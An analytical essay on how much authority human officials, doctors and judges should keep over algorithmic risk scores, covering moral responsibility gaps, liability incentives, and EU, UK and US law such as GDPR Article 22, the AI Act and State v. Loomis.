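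Pozzi and colleagues conclude that doctors and machines should no longer be treated as competitors for authority. They think a machine's output is seldom enough on its own, with the detection of diabetic eye disease from images as an exception. They think Dr Parker should treat the disagreement as a reason to reconsider, and perhaps to prescribe a short course of blood thinners instead of a full dose or none. They reject any standard procedure for resolving disagreements.

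This advice is sensible when there is time to think, but it gives too little weight to the other 30 disagreements, in which the doctor has the same facts as the machine or fewer. In those cases, she will usually do better to disregard her own reading. The machine can therefore have authority over how to weigh the facts it has without having authority over the whole case. A compromise also needs its own justification, so a short course makes sense if it protects the patient nearly as well with less bleeding, but not merely because it lies between two opinions.

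Leaving every dispute to the doctor's discretion also has a drawback, because a hospital without a standard procedure gives its doctors no guidance on when to overrule the machine. Pozzi and colleagues criticise ethical guidelines for the same omission, since they require that humans be able to overrule a machine without saying when they should. They mention an accident on a rollercoaster at Alton Towers, a British theme park, in which five people were seriously injured after someone overruled a computerised safety system.

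### Disagreements about values

Dr Parker and PE-TER may also agree on every probability and still recommend different treatments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full dose of blood thinners would prevent a dangerous clot in 4 of every 100 such patients and cause a serious bleed in 6. The patient should take the drug if a clot is twice as bad as a bleed, but not if the two are equally bad. Pozzi and colleagues observe that both recommendations can be cautious, because one guards against clots and the other against bleeding.

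The patient's view of the two dangers should usually decide, because he has to live with the result and a better prediction would not settle the disagreement. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* warns that patients cannot reasonably judge between a doctor and a machine if they are not equipped to assess either. But Dr Parker can tell her patient the two risks and ask which he fears more, without asking him which is the better expert. If his answer changes the recommendation, the patient has prevailed, and the change doesn't mean that the doctor or the machine was wrong about the medicine.

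### Giving reasons

One argument for human authority, which doesn't depend on the human being more accurate, is that people deserve reasons for decisions that harm them. Reasons help to correct mistakes. If a claimant learns that her payments stopped because of wages from a certain employer, she can reply that the wages belong to someone else with the same name. She couldn't do that if she learned only her score. But a simple points table could give her the same information, so this benefit doesn't require a human to have the final say.

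Human experts cannot always give reasons either. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* notes that an expert may recognise a lesion at a glance without being able to say how. It still distinguishes a colleague from a model in clinical diagnosis, partly because others can question the colleague and hold her to account. Millar and Kerr admit a related weakness in their own argument, which is that a machine's record explains why the hospital relied on it but not why it gave a particular patient a particular diagnosis.

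A person can fill that gap only if she has examined the case. If an official stops a payment because of a score and thinks of reasons afterwards, the claimant gets an explanation unrelated to the decision, which may be worse than honestly citing the score. The need for reasons therefore supports giving officials enough time and information to form their own view, but it doesn't support adding a human signature to a decision that nobody has considered.

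### Mercy

A judge shows mercy when she treats someone more leniently than the rules or their conduct justify. She might accept that a man has a 60 per cent chance of reoffending and still let him go home because his daughter is dying. She doesn't disagree with the prediction, so evidence that the machine predicts better than she does doesn't count against her decision. A court could leave the prediction entirely to the machine and still let the judge be merciful.

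A court could also write a rule that reduces the sentence of anyone with a dying child, and a machine could apply it. The rule would remove some of what people value in mercy, because a defendant who qualifies could demand the reduction as a right. But other people would gain, because judges can use their discretion unequally, as they did with the bail recommendations in Kentucky.

Mercy can justify letting a judge release someone the machine would detain, but not the reverse. A court that wanted to preserve mercy could let judges override the machine only to release defendants, and publish who benefits from these overrides. It would also have to consider the people a released defendant might harm, who have not agreed to take that risk for the sake of his family.

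### Being judged by a person

Sentencing may be the hardest decision to hand over to a machine. *Justice by Algorithm* argues that condemning the offender is a valuable part of sentencing, and that algorithms threaten it even if they only advise the judge and even if they equal human abilities. By passing sentence, a judge tells the offender that the community holds him responsible for a wrong. If the judge has only read out an algorithm's result, it is unclear whether anyone has condemned the offender.

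The argument applies only to decisions that condemn someone, and many risk judgments do not. Diagnosing a clot condemns nobody, and neither does choosing which restaurant to inspect. Bail is meant to manage risk before a trial has established guilt, so a judge who uses a bail decision to express condemnation has misunderstood its purpose. A finding of benefit fraud is closer to a criminal sentence, because it accuses the claimant of dishonesty, but the choice of which claimants to investigate is not.

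*Justice by Algorithm* calls for "meaningful public control" of algorithms in sentencing and strict limits on how developers design them. Letting judges overrule a commercial tool in each case does not meet this demand, because the public still has little control over the tool if judges cannot find out how it works.

People may also want a human to hear them simply because they find it degrading to have a machine decide their future. That wish deserves some weight, but the harm done by granting it depends on how much worse the human decides. If a human is right in 70 cases out of 100 and a machine in 90, the human makes 20 more mistakes. Some of those mistakes send people to jail who would have done no harm, and many of those people might prefer the machine.

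An institution could let the people affected choose between the human and the machine. A patient who prefers the less accurate doctor mostly bears the consequences himself, so a hospital has good reason to respect that choice. A defendant who chooses a judge over a more accurate formula may put other people in danger if the judge wrongly releases him. He could also wait to see the formula's prediction and ask for a judge only if it is unfavourable. A court that offered the choice would have to either make him decide before he saw the prediction, or allow a human hearing as an appeal and accept that only defendants with unfavourable predictions would use it.

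## Who is responsible when the decision turns out badly?

Some decisions will harm people, whether a person or a machine makes the final decision. Suppose the benefit office stops a claimant's payments, and she loses her flat before anyone notices that the wages on her record belong to another woman with the same name. A clerk matched the wages to the wrong woman, developers built the model that flagged her, a manager decided to use it, and an official signed the letter. Each of them helped cause the harm, but that doesn't mean any of them deserves blame.

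*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, distinguishes three kinds of responsibility using the example of a scientist who drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. If she dropped it because a fly in her eye made her stumble, she is only causally responsible. If she dropped it on purpose, she is also morally responsible, so others may justifiably blame or punish her. Her role responsibility consists of the duties that come with her job, such as checking the tubes for cracks.

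Moral responsibility usually requires control and knowledge. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects a drug from a wrongly labelled bottle lacks knowledge. But people aren't excused for not knowing something they should have known. A driver who causes a crash by running a red light is responsible even if she didn't know that red means stop.

### Machines that their makers cannot predict

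Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody has enough control over some learning machines to deserve blame for what they do. With an ordinary product, the user learns from the instructions what to expect, and she takes on responsibility along with control. For example, she is responsible if she burns down her house with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

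A machine that keeps learning after its sale fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The system did not malfunction either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap", in which they cause harm and nobody can justly be blamed.

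A human expert could check every output and take responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this remedy for a system that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images, because the system is meant for places that have no senior pathologist. If every machine came with an expert, he says, nobody would need the machine. His objection is weaker for courts and benefit offices that use risk scores, since they already employ people who could check the scores, though those people may not have the time and information to do it.

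Matthias's argument also applies poorly to many of the tools that courts use. A clerk can work out a defendant's PSA score by hand from a fixed formula, so the formula's makers can predict every score. They can't predict which of the defendants it rates as dangerous would have behaved well, but that uncertainty existed long before machines could learn. The benefit office similarly knows that about 420 of its 500 flags are wrong, but not which ones.

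### Responsibility for delegating

People can be responsible for taking a risk even if they have no control when the harm occurs. In an example from *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a man with epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not have steered away, but he knew he might have a seizure and chose to drive anyway. The chapter applies the same reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and to the owner of a self-driving car. Both know what kinds of accident can happen, even though they don't know when one will. On this view, a responsibility gap remains only where nobody could have foreseen the harm or another condition for responsibility is missing.

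If the benefit office's manager lets the model stop payments without an investigation, she can foresee that about five in six of the people affected will be honest. She can't defend herself by saying she didn't know a particular claimant would be harmed.

Knowingly taking a risk isn't always wrong; hospitals do it whenever they operate. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, therefore separates two questions: whose decision led to the harm, and whether that person deserves blame. In one of her examples, a care home uses robots to help residents stand up. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders. Nobody foresaw the injury, and perhaps nobody was careless.

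Porter traces such harms to the people who decided to delegate the task, including those who designed, approved or deployed the machine. They deserve blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of delegating did not justify the risk. The manager of the care home would then have to answer for Tom's injury, but he might be able to defend his decision, since the robots spare his staff exhausting work and he could show that physical therapists helped develop them.

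*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a stricter view, held by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. If a hospital's managers let a machine divide the budget, Di Nucci thinks they remain as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the decision that follows is not. For instance, two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field have acted sensibly whatever the arbitrator decides. The comparison helps the benefit office's manager less, because a model can't answer for its decisions as an arbitrator can. The manager also chose the threshold, which affects how many honest people are flagged more than anything in the model does.

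When many people contribute to a harm, each can blame the others. Nearly 200 people died in 1987 when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Belgium. A crew member had gone to sleep without closing the doors, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design made the accident worse. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats the disaster as a case where we have to work out who was responsible for what, not one where nobody was responsible. Before using a model, an office can make that easier by recording who approved the data, who set the threshold and who can switch the model off.

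### Control that means something

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what an organisation must do to keep people responsible for its machines' actions. They began with autonomous weapons, where governments widely accepted that humans should keep "meaningful" control but had not agreed on what that meant. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but doesn't control it. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control, called tracking and tracing.

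Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant facts and moral reasons, so that it would act differently if they changed. One image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A model for detecting benefit fraud could fail in the same way if it learned that people who commit fraud often change address. It would flag a woman who had moved three times to escape a violent husband. The model might be precise overall, but it would be responding to her moves, not to any sign of dishonesty.

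The tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one human involved in designing or operating the system. Responsibility can begin well before the harm. A drunk driver may be in no state to steer, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to pilots, who normally defer to a collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot should check before the flight whether he will be able to do his duty in that cockpit. If he fails to check and then cannot prevent a collision, he may be responsible. If he did all he could, responsibility may pass to the engineers or inspectors he relied on. Designers must also enable users to make these checks.

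If the vendor of a commercial risk tool such as COMPAS won't say how it works, a judge can't check what the tool responds to, so it would be unfair to treat her as the person in control of it. The court administrators who bought the tool on those terms bear more responsibility.

Meeting both conditions doesn't make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can have meaningful control over a machine and still use the machine for bad ends. For example, an office that deliberately set a very low threshold to frighten people out of claiming would have no responsibility gap.

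### Choices that nobody should have to answer for

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome when people face tragic choices, in which they have to sacrifice one moral obligation to meet another and neither clearly outweighs the other. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may still feel that she has failed the other, however well she chose. Someone else could make the choice for her, but that person would then carry the burden. Danaher compares this with the content moderators whom Facebook pays to look at traumatic material so that its users don't have to. A machine can make the choice without suffering, but this relieves the doctor only if other people accept that she isn't responsible for the outcome and don't look for someone to blame.

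He limits the argument to reliable systems and truly tragic choices. A caseworker in St. Louis with one housing place and two desperate families may face such a choice, but an official deciding whether a claimant committed fraud does not. Either the wages are the claimant's or they aren't, and a phone call to the employer may settle it. Most of the risk judgments that offices hand to machines also have a right answer that nobody yet knows. Relieving officials of responsibility for these judgments would remove a reason to check the facts.

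The choice of a threshold comes closer to being tragic, since any threshold either harms some honest claimants or loses some public money. Using a machine doesn't remove that choice. Danaher discusses the dispute over COMPAS that began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. The debate showed that a tool can't satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once. Some researchers see an advantage in this, because whoever writes the formula has to state a compromise that judges could leave vague. Danaher answers that designers can also build systems that hide how they balance competing values, and that this may sometimes be better. In a public office, hiding the compromise would usually be worse, because the people it harms couldn't challenge it.

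Welcoming a responsibility gap could also help people who only want to avoid blame. Danaher discusses "agency laundering", in which an organisation obscures its part in a harm by pointing to a machine. The philosophers who coined the term cite Facebook, which denied responsibility for antisemitic advertising categories that its algorithm had generated, although it controlled the algorithm and profited from the advertisements. As a safeguard, Danaher proposes that people openly discuss whether a choice is really tragic before anyone delegates it.

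*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* offers another reason not to fear gaps. Blame serves partly to prevent a harm from recurring, but a programmer may be able to do that by correcting the software. Blame also affirms that the victim mattered, but so can other things, such as a funeral for a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon. The claimant who lost her flat might accept a corrected record and a sincere apology without wanting anyone punished. Somebody must still have the duty to correct the record and apologise, so this argument makes role responsibility more important.

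### The moral crumple zone

Philosophers worry that nobody will take the blame, but people who work with machines have reason to fear being blamed themselves. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person who absorbs the blame for a system a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. According to Danaher, she argues that people may unfairly blame the user of an automated driving system, who typically had no say in its design or operation, instead of the companies that own and control it.

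In one of Porter's examples, a self-driving car takes a detour down a tree-lined street, where striped shadows delay its detection of a child who has run into the road. The car then tells its owner, Jacinta, to take over, but gives her too little time, and it hits the child. The car's log would record that Jacinta was in charge at the moment of impact.

The argument about the epileptic driver could make matters worse for Jacinta, since *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* names the occupant of a self-driving car as an obvious person to hold responsible. She did choose to use the car, but the manufacturer knew far more than she did about how it handles shadows, whereas the driver with epilepsy probably knew more about his seizures than anyone else on the road. Responsibility for delegating should depend on how much each person knew and how much choice each had.

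An official who reviews flags at the benefit office may have had no choice. Suppose the model recommends stopping 500 payments, and her manager gives her four minutes for each file, although a full inquiry takes five hours. She signs every letter, and 420 of them go to honest people. The mistake was her manager's, for not giving her enough time to check the files.

She is in a moral crumple zone if a careful person with her time, information and powers would probably have let the same error through. If the letter about the namesake was at the front of the file, four minutes were enough to find it, and she shares the blame for missing it. If another department had the letter, she could not have known about it. If she read it but the software didn't allow her to clear the flag, she knew about the error but could not correct it. She may also be at fault for something other than the error, such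 as signing a false statement that she had investigated.

The detective who obtained the warrant for Robert Williams in Detroit could have caught the mistake by checking where Williams was on the day of the theft. The magistrate had less chance of noticing it because he never received the video, though he could have asked to see it. When many people approve a decision, several can therefore look responsible on paper even though only one or two could easily have prevented the harm.

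### Negligence and the machine's record

Whether someone was legally negligent is a narrower question than whether they deserve blame. To prove negligence, an injured patient generally has to show that the hospital owed her a duty of care, that it fell below the standard of reasonable care, and that this caused her injury. A wrong diagnosis isn't negligent if a reasonable doctor could have made it.

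Millar and Kerr describe how a court would handle a doctor's mistaken diagnosis. Other doctors would testify about how and why she reached it and whether it was sound, and the judge would decide whether she had met the standard. If a machine made the diagnosis, there might be no established standard and nobody who could explain its reasoning. Product liability, the law on defective goods, may not help either, because a machine that is right nine times in ten can be wrong the tenth time without being defective.

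They find it paradoxical that the hospital relied on the machine because of its record, yet that record can't explain why the machine got this patient's diagnosis wrong. In court, the hospital would have to defend a decision that harmed a patient after a human expert had advised against it, and its only argument would be that the machine does better on average.

That reason may be better than it sounds. A doctor who prescribes the most effective drug doesn't have to explain why it failed in one patient, because her decision was reasonable when she made it. If a court is deciding whether the hospital acted reasonably in using the machine, the machine's record is relevant evidence. Matthias objects that a statistic can't settle who is responsible because it doesn't guarantee against error. He is right that it doesn't settle the matter, but negligence law doesn't require doctors to guarantee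 against error either.

A machine's record is a weaker defence if the patient differs from most of those it has diagnosed. Suppose a machine is right for 92 per cent of common cases but only 52 per cent of an unusual group that makes up 5 per cent of patients. Overall, it is right 90 per cent of the time. A doctor who is right 70 per cent of the time in both groups is worse overall but much better for the unusual patients. If a hospital knew about this difference, or should have checked for it, it could not reasonably use the 90 per cent figure to defend following the machine for an unusual patient. The patient's lawyer therefore doesn't need to understand the machine's reasoning to show that the hospital was careless, and may only need its results on similar patients.

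The face-recognition lawsuits, though not about medical negligence, show that a serious error may not lead to a finding of fault. Porcha Woodruff lost her case against Detroit, and Williams settled his, so no court ruled on who should have stopped his arrest.

### How the fear of blame changes overrides

The threat of liability also affects decisions before anything goes wrong. A doctor can cite the machine's record in her defence only if she followed its judgment, so she may follow it even when she has good reason to think it wrong.

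Suppose she thinks only about blame, and that on a yes-or-no question her chance of being right when she disagrees with the machine is q. Overruling it is the safer choice for her if

(1 − q) × blame for a wrong override < q × blame for wrongly following the machine.

If an expert gets equal blame for wrongly overruling the machine and for wrongly following it, she will overrule it whenever she is more likely than not to be right. If wrongly overruling it brings four times as much blame, she will overrule it only when she is more than 80 per cent sure.

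The table applies this to the earlier example of a doctor who disagrees with the machine in 34 cases out of 100. She is right in 3 of the 4 cases where she has extra facts, but in only 4 of the other 30.

| Blame for a wrong override compared with wrongly following | How sure she must be to override | Cases she overrides | Correct decisions in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-ninth as much | More than 10% | All 34 | 70 |
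| The same | More than 50% | The 4 with extra facts | 92 |
| Four times as much | More than 80% | None | 90 |

Blaming the doctor heavily for overrides makes her redundant, because she gives up the few good overrides along with the bad ones. Blaming her heavily for following the machine does more damage in this example, because she then overrules it far too often. Blaming both mistakes equally gives the best result, provided that they do equal harm to patients. Real doctors also care about their patients and don't know the odds this exactly, so blame probably affects them less.

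A hospital can reduce this pressure by recording which reasons for overriding the machine usually prove right. A doctor who overrides it for one of those reasons then also has a record to cite. She should write down her reason at the time, because an explanation first given after the patient is harmed will be less convincing.

Flags create a similar pressure on people who dismiss them. If the official at the benefit office clears a flagged claimant who later proves to be a fraud, the file will show that she dismissed a correct flag. An investigator who looks only at that file may think she ignored an obvious danger, because he doesn't see the 420 flags that were wrong. The English chief inspector had the same worry about ignoring a high score. To judge the official fairly, the investigator needs to know that only 16 per cent of flags are right, and what she did to check this one.

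Officials who expect blame only for missed frauds will keep payments suspended while they look for more evidence, and honest claimants will go unpaid. An office could correct this by compensating them whether or not anyone was at fault. Danaher suggests something similar, a social insurance fund for people who suffer serious, unexpected harm from a delegated decision. At the benefit office the harm is expected, so the money should come from the office's own budget.

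Suppose the office pays £300 to every honest person whose payments it wrongly stops. If it stops all 500 flagged payments without investigating, compensation will cost £126,000, more than the £120,000 it saves by stopping 80 frauds worth £1,500 each. Investigating every flag before stopping any payments would cost £100,000 and catch the same frauds. The manager would then have a financial reason to give her officials five hours for each file instead of four minutes.

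## What does the law require of the person who signs off?

An office that gives its officials four minutes per flagged file may be breaking the law as well as wronging its claimants. In the European Union, a decision still counts as automated if the official who signed it had no real say. Courts in common-law countries have long taken a similar view of officials who adopt someone else's conclusion without considering the case.

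### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them as seriously. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. The Netherlands uses the last exception for government decisions that do not rely on profiling. Its legislators gave child benefit as an example, because the rules leave so little to judge that a human would add nothing.

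In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice (CJEU), the EU's highest court, made it harder to avoid the rule by having somebody sign, which the word "solely" seems to allow. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts, had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what the information was based on. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the weights secret and said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

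The CJEU disagreed. A German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score they receive is too low. The CJEU held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise nobody would owe the woman an explanation, since SCHUFA would only have prepared the decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

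Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on a factual finding about what banks do. The same score could therefore be a decision for one bank and only advice for another. By the same reasoning, the benefit office's flag is probably the real decision if its official spends four minutes on each of the 500 files and stops every payment, but not if she investigates every file and clears 420.

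The court did not say how often someone must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. The rate alone would be a poor test, since even a careful official will nearly always agree with a very good model. An official who clears one file in five without reading any of them will follow the model less often, but without exercising any human judgment.

### What counts as involvement

European data-protection authorities say in joint guidelines that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tried to make this more concrete in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). A decision may still count as solely automated if the reviewer has no opportunity to ask whether something outside the algorithm's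 data matters.

Most of the draft's examples involve facts that the algorithm misread or didn't have. A misplaced comma makes an amount look fraudulent, or an address is missing because the person is entitled to keep it secret. A warehouse worker who seems to be underperforming clocked in late because he had been to the dentist. The draft also describes a recruiter who concludes after an interview that a candidate lacks leadership, then doubts herself because an algorithm has given the candidate's letter a 9. Her impression is harder to defend than a numerical score.

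Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published its final guidance in July 2025. It warned in the announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome. It left open when a decision affects someone seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar line. Its paper (EDPS, 2025) lists among its "wrong assumptions" that a system is not automated if a human supervises it, and that human operators have the authority to decide.

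These documents mostly concern whether the reviewer has the time, information and power to disagree. They do not make a decision's legality depend on whether her disagreements improve the results. Most of the judges in the bail study would probably have met this standard of meaningful human involvement, since they were free to depart from the algorithm and often did, yet their overrides made the decisions worse.

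### Choosing whom to check

Many offices use a score only to choose whom to investigate, and Article 22 is less strict about that. In 2024 the Dutch tax ministry asked the data-protection authority about software that sorts tax returns. Returns that trigger none of the software's rules are assessed automatically, and the others may go to an official. The authority replied in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) that the sorting itself is an automated decision, but that a request for more information, or an ordinary check that people can expect, does not normally affect anyone seriously enough to fall under Article 22's ban.

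That changes if the computer alone triggers an unannounced home visit, or if the office automatically shares its suspicion with other agencies. It also changes if being picked one year is a reason to be picked the next, so that the same people face repeated inquiries. The person who intervenes has to do so before the selection has consequences, and she has to know how the selection rule works. An official who knows only that a file is on her list does not meet that standard, however long she spends on the file.

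The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens would let public bodies select cases by risk without a special law, on five conditions. They must check for discrimination before they start and again at intervals. The selection may have consequences only after a person has intervened, and it must not automatically have other serious effects. People must be able to find out that a public body selected them, and why, by the time they receive the decision.

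The authority has doubts about whether the Dutch tax office, the Belastingdienst, meets these standards. According to the office, one of the authority's concerns was that meaningful intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the office could not yet show that it did. To prove that officials intervene meaningfully, an office needs a record of what each official checked and found, because a file containing only a flag and a signature looks the same whether the official spent four minutes or five hours on it.

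### Passengers whom a computer picks out

The Court of Justice has gone further where a match could lead to a police inquiry. Under an EU directive, airlines send booking data to special police units, which automatically compare it with databases and preset criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. A person must review each match individually before the unit passes it on.

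The court had a practical reason for this. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five out of six people the computer had flagged were not of interest. The benefit office's flags are wrong about as often. Nobody can be sure that the reviewers cleared the right people, but without them the police would have received about six times as many names.

The judgment also requires governments to give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, and units to keep records so that others can check the reviews. Where the reviewer and the computer disagree, the authorities must, where appropriate, prefer the reviewer's result. This is roughly the opposite of what Millar and Kerr recommend for expert machines, but the two positions are compatible. A computer that is wrong five times in six has no track record that would justify deferring to it, and a reviewer who finds that a passenger merely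 shares a suspect's name has a decisive reason to reject the match.

The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human involvement. It was concerned that people might be unable to challenge a match if nobody could explain it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens infers that a public body may not select people by criteria that nobody can properly test, and gives the weights in a neural network as an example. This reading would exclude some of the most accurate models, including ones that stay fixed after training, but not a points table like the PSA.

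### The AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Police may therefore not use software to list likely burglars by age, debts and neighbourhood alone, but they may use it to help assess the involvement of a man whose fingerprints were found on the window of a burgled house.

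A score built from past convictions, like the English police force's, is harder to classify under the Act. Convictions are verifiable facts, but they are not linked to the crime that the software predicts. Elsewhere, the Act classes tools that predict reoffending without relying solely on profiling as "high-risk", which means they are allowed under conditions. To comply, a police force would have to show what besides profiling went into its assessment.

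The high-risk category also covers many of the tools used in courts, welfare offices and border control. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, though awareness may not be enough, since people can know about a bias and still have it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which is more useful than awareness to an official who has four minutes for each file.

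When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric features, Article 14 forbids anyone to act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law can exempt police and border authorities where this rule would be disproportionate. The second person, like Detroit's second examiner, only judges the same resemblance again, but Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams also requires independent evidence.

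The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The EU separated its amendments to the AI Act from a wider package of reforms so it could extend the deadline in time (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July. They postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems such as risk scores and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They do not affect the ban in Article 5, which has applied since February 2025.

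### Changes to Article 22

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data-protection provisions took effect in February 2026, lifts the general ban on letting a machine make a serious decision alone. An organisation may now do so if it tells the person affected, lets her respond and contest the decision, and has a human intervene when she asks. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health and ethnicity, which benefit files often contain. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers specify what counts as such involvement.

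In practice, this moves the human from before the decision to after it. Suppose the benefit office's model stops all 500 flagged payments, and a person investigates only if the claimant objects. If 60 per cent of the honest claimants and 20 per cent of the fraudulent ones object, officials carry out 268 inquiries instead of 500 and save 1,160 hours. But the 168 honest people who never object lose their payments permanently, and the 252 who do object go without money while they wait.

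The European Commission proposed loosening the EU's version too. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, objected that this would abandon the general ban. According to the campaign network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the member states' draft compromise of March 2026 left the change out.

| Rule | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No serious decision by a machine alone, with three exceptions | Since May 2018 |
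| AI Act, Article 5 | No prediction of crime from profiling alone | Since February 2025 |
| UK's replacement for Article 22 | Human intervention on request after most automated decisions | Since February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Systems that people can oversee, and two people to verify a biometric match | From December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

### Officials who must decide for themselves

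Common-law courts had a rule for this problem before risk scores existed. If a statute gives an official discretion, she may follow a policy, but she may not "fetter" her discretion by refusing to consider exceptions. In *British Oxygen* (1970), a ministry could pay grants towards new equipment but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the ministry could have such a policy as long as it would listen to anyone with something new to say.

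An official also may not let someone else make the decision for her. In *Lavender* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel from farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made it. A benefit office that stopped payments whenever the model flagged a claim would be in a similar position if the statute gave the decision to an official. A policy of normally following the score would be lawful if it required officials to read any letter a claimant sent, and they did so.

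This rule protects people only where the official has discretion. If a statute fixes the amount of a benefit, there is no discretion to fetter, so a claimant has to argue instead that the office got the facts wrong.

Courts can also apply the requirement for a human mind in a way that hurts the citizen. In the Australian case *Pintarich* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that seemed to let him settle his debt, including interest, for a lump sum. He paid, and the tax office later demanded more interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a binding decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. On that reasoning, an office could disown a computer-generated letter if its terms were too favourable to the recipient.

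### Risk scores in sentencing

The best-known American case concerns COMPAS. Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge mentioned in court that a COMPAS report rated Loomis as high risk, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the secret formula and that he was being judged by other people's behaviour.

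In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It said judges may consider a risk score but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports must also warn judges that the vendor keeps its method secret, that the scores describe groups, and that some studies have raised concerns about bias against minorities.

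Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, finds this reasoning circular. The court accepted the score partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to show the judge a score that is not allowed to change any.

A defender of the judgment could reply that the court still allows judges to use the score to set the conditions of probation, or to find low-risk offenders who can safely avoid prison. The first use is a real answer, but the second brings the difficulty back. A judge who spares one offender prison because of his low score, and imprisons another who has a high score, has let the score help determine who goes to prison.

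### Can a flag justify a stop or an arrest?

American police need probable cause to arrest someone, but only "reasonable suspicion" to stop them briefly. Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), officers have had to justify a stop with specific facts, not a hunch. The Supreme Court has refused to express probable cause as a percentage, so nobody can say whether a flag that is right 16 per cent of the time, or 60, is good enough. The closest comparisons are the court's decisions about informants and sniffer dogs.

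In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Police found the man, searched him and found the gun. The court ruled the search unlawful because the accurate description showed only that the caller knew what the man looked like, not that the caller knew about the gun. A risk score has the same weakness if it is matched to the right person but nothing shows that its prediction is reliable.

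*Florida v. Harris* (2013) is more favourable to machines. A dog's alert can provide probable cause if the dog has performed reliably in controlled tests, though the defendant may challenge the evidence of its reliability. A well-tested algorithm could presumably qualify too. But controlled tests can badly mislead a court if guilty cases are much more common in them than on the street, just as a trial on an evenly mixed sample would mislead the benefit office. A defence lawyer should ask how often the alerts are right in actual use.

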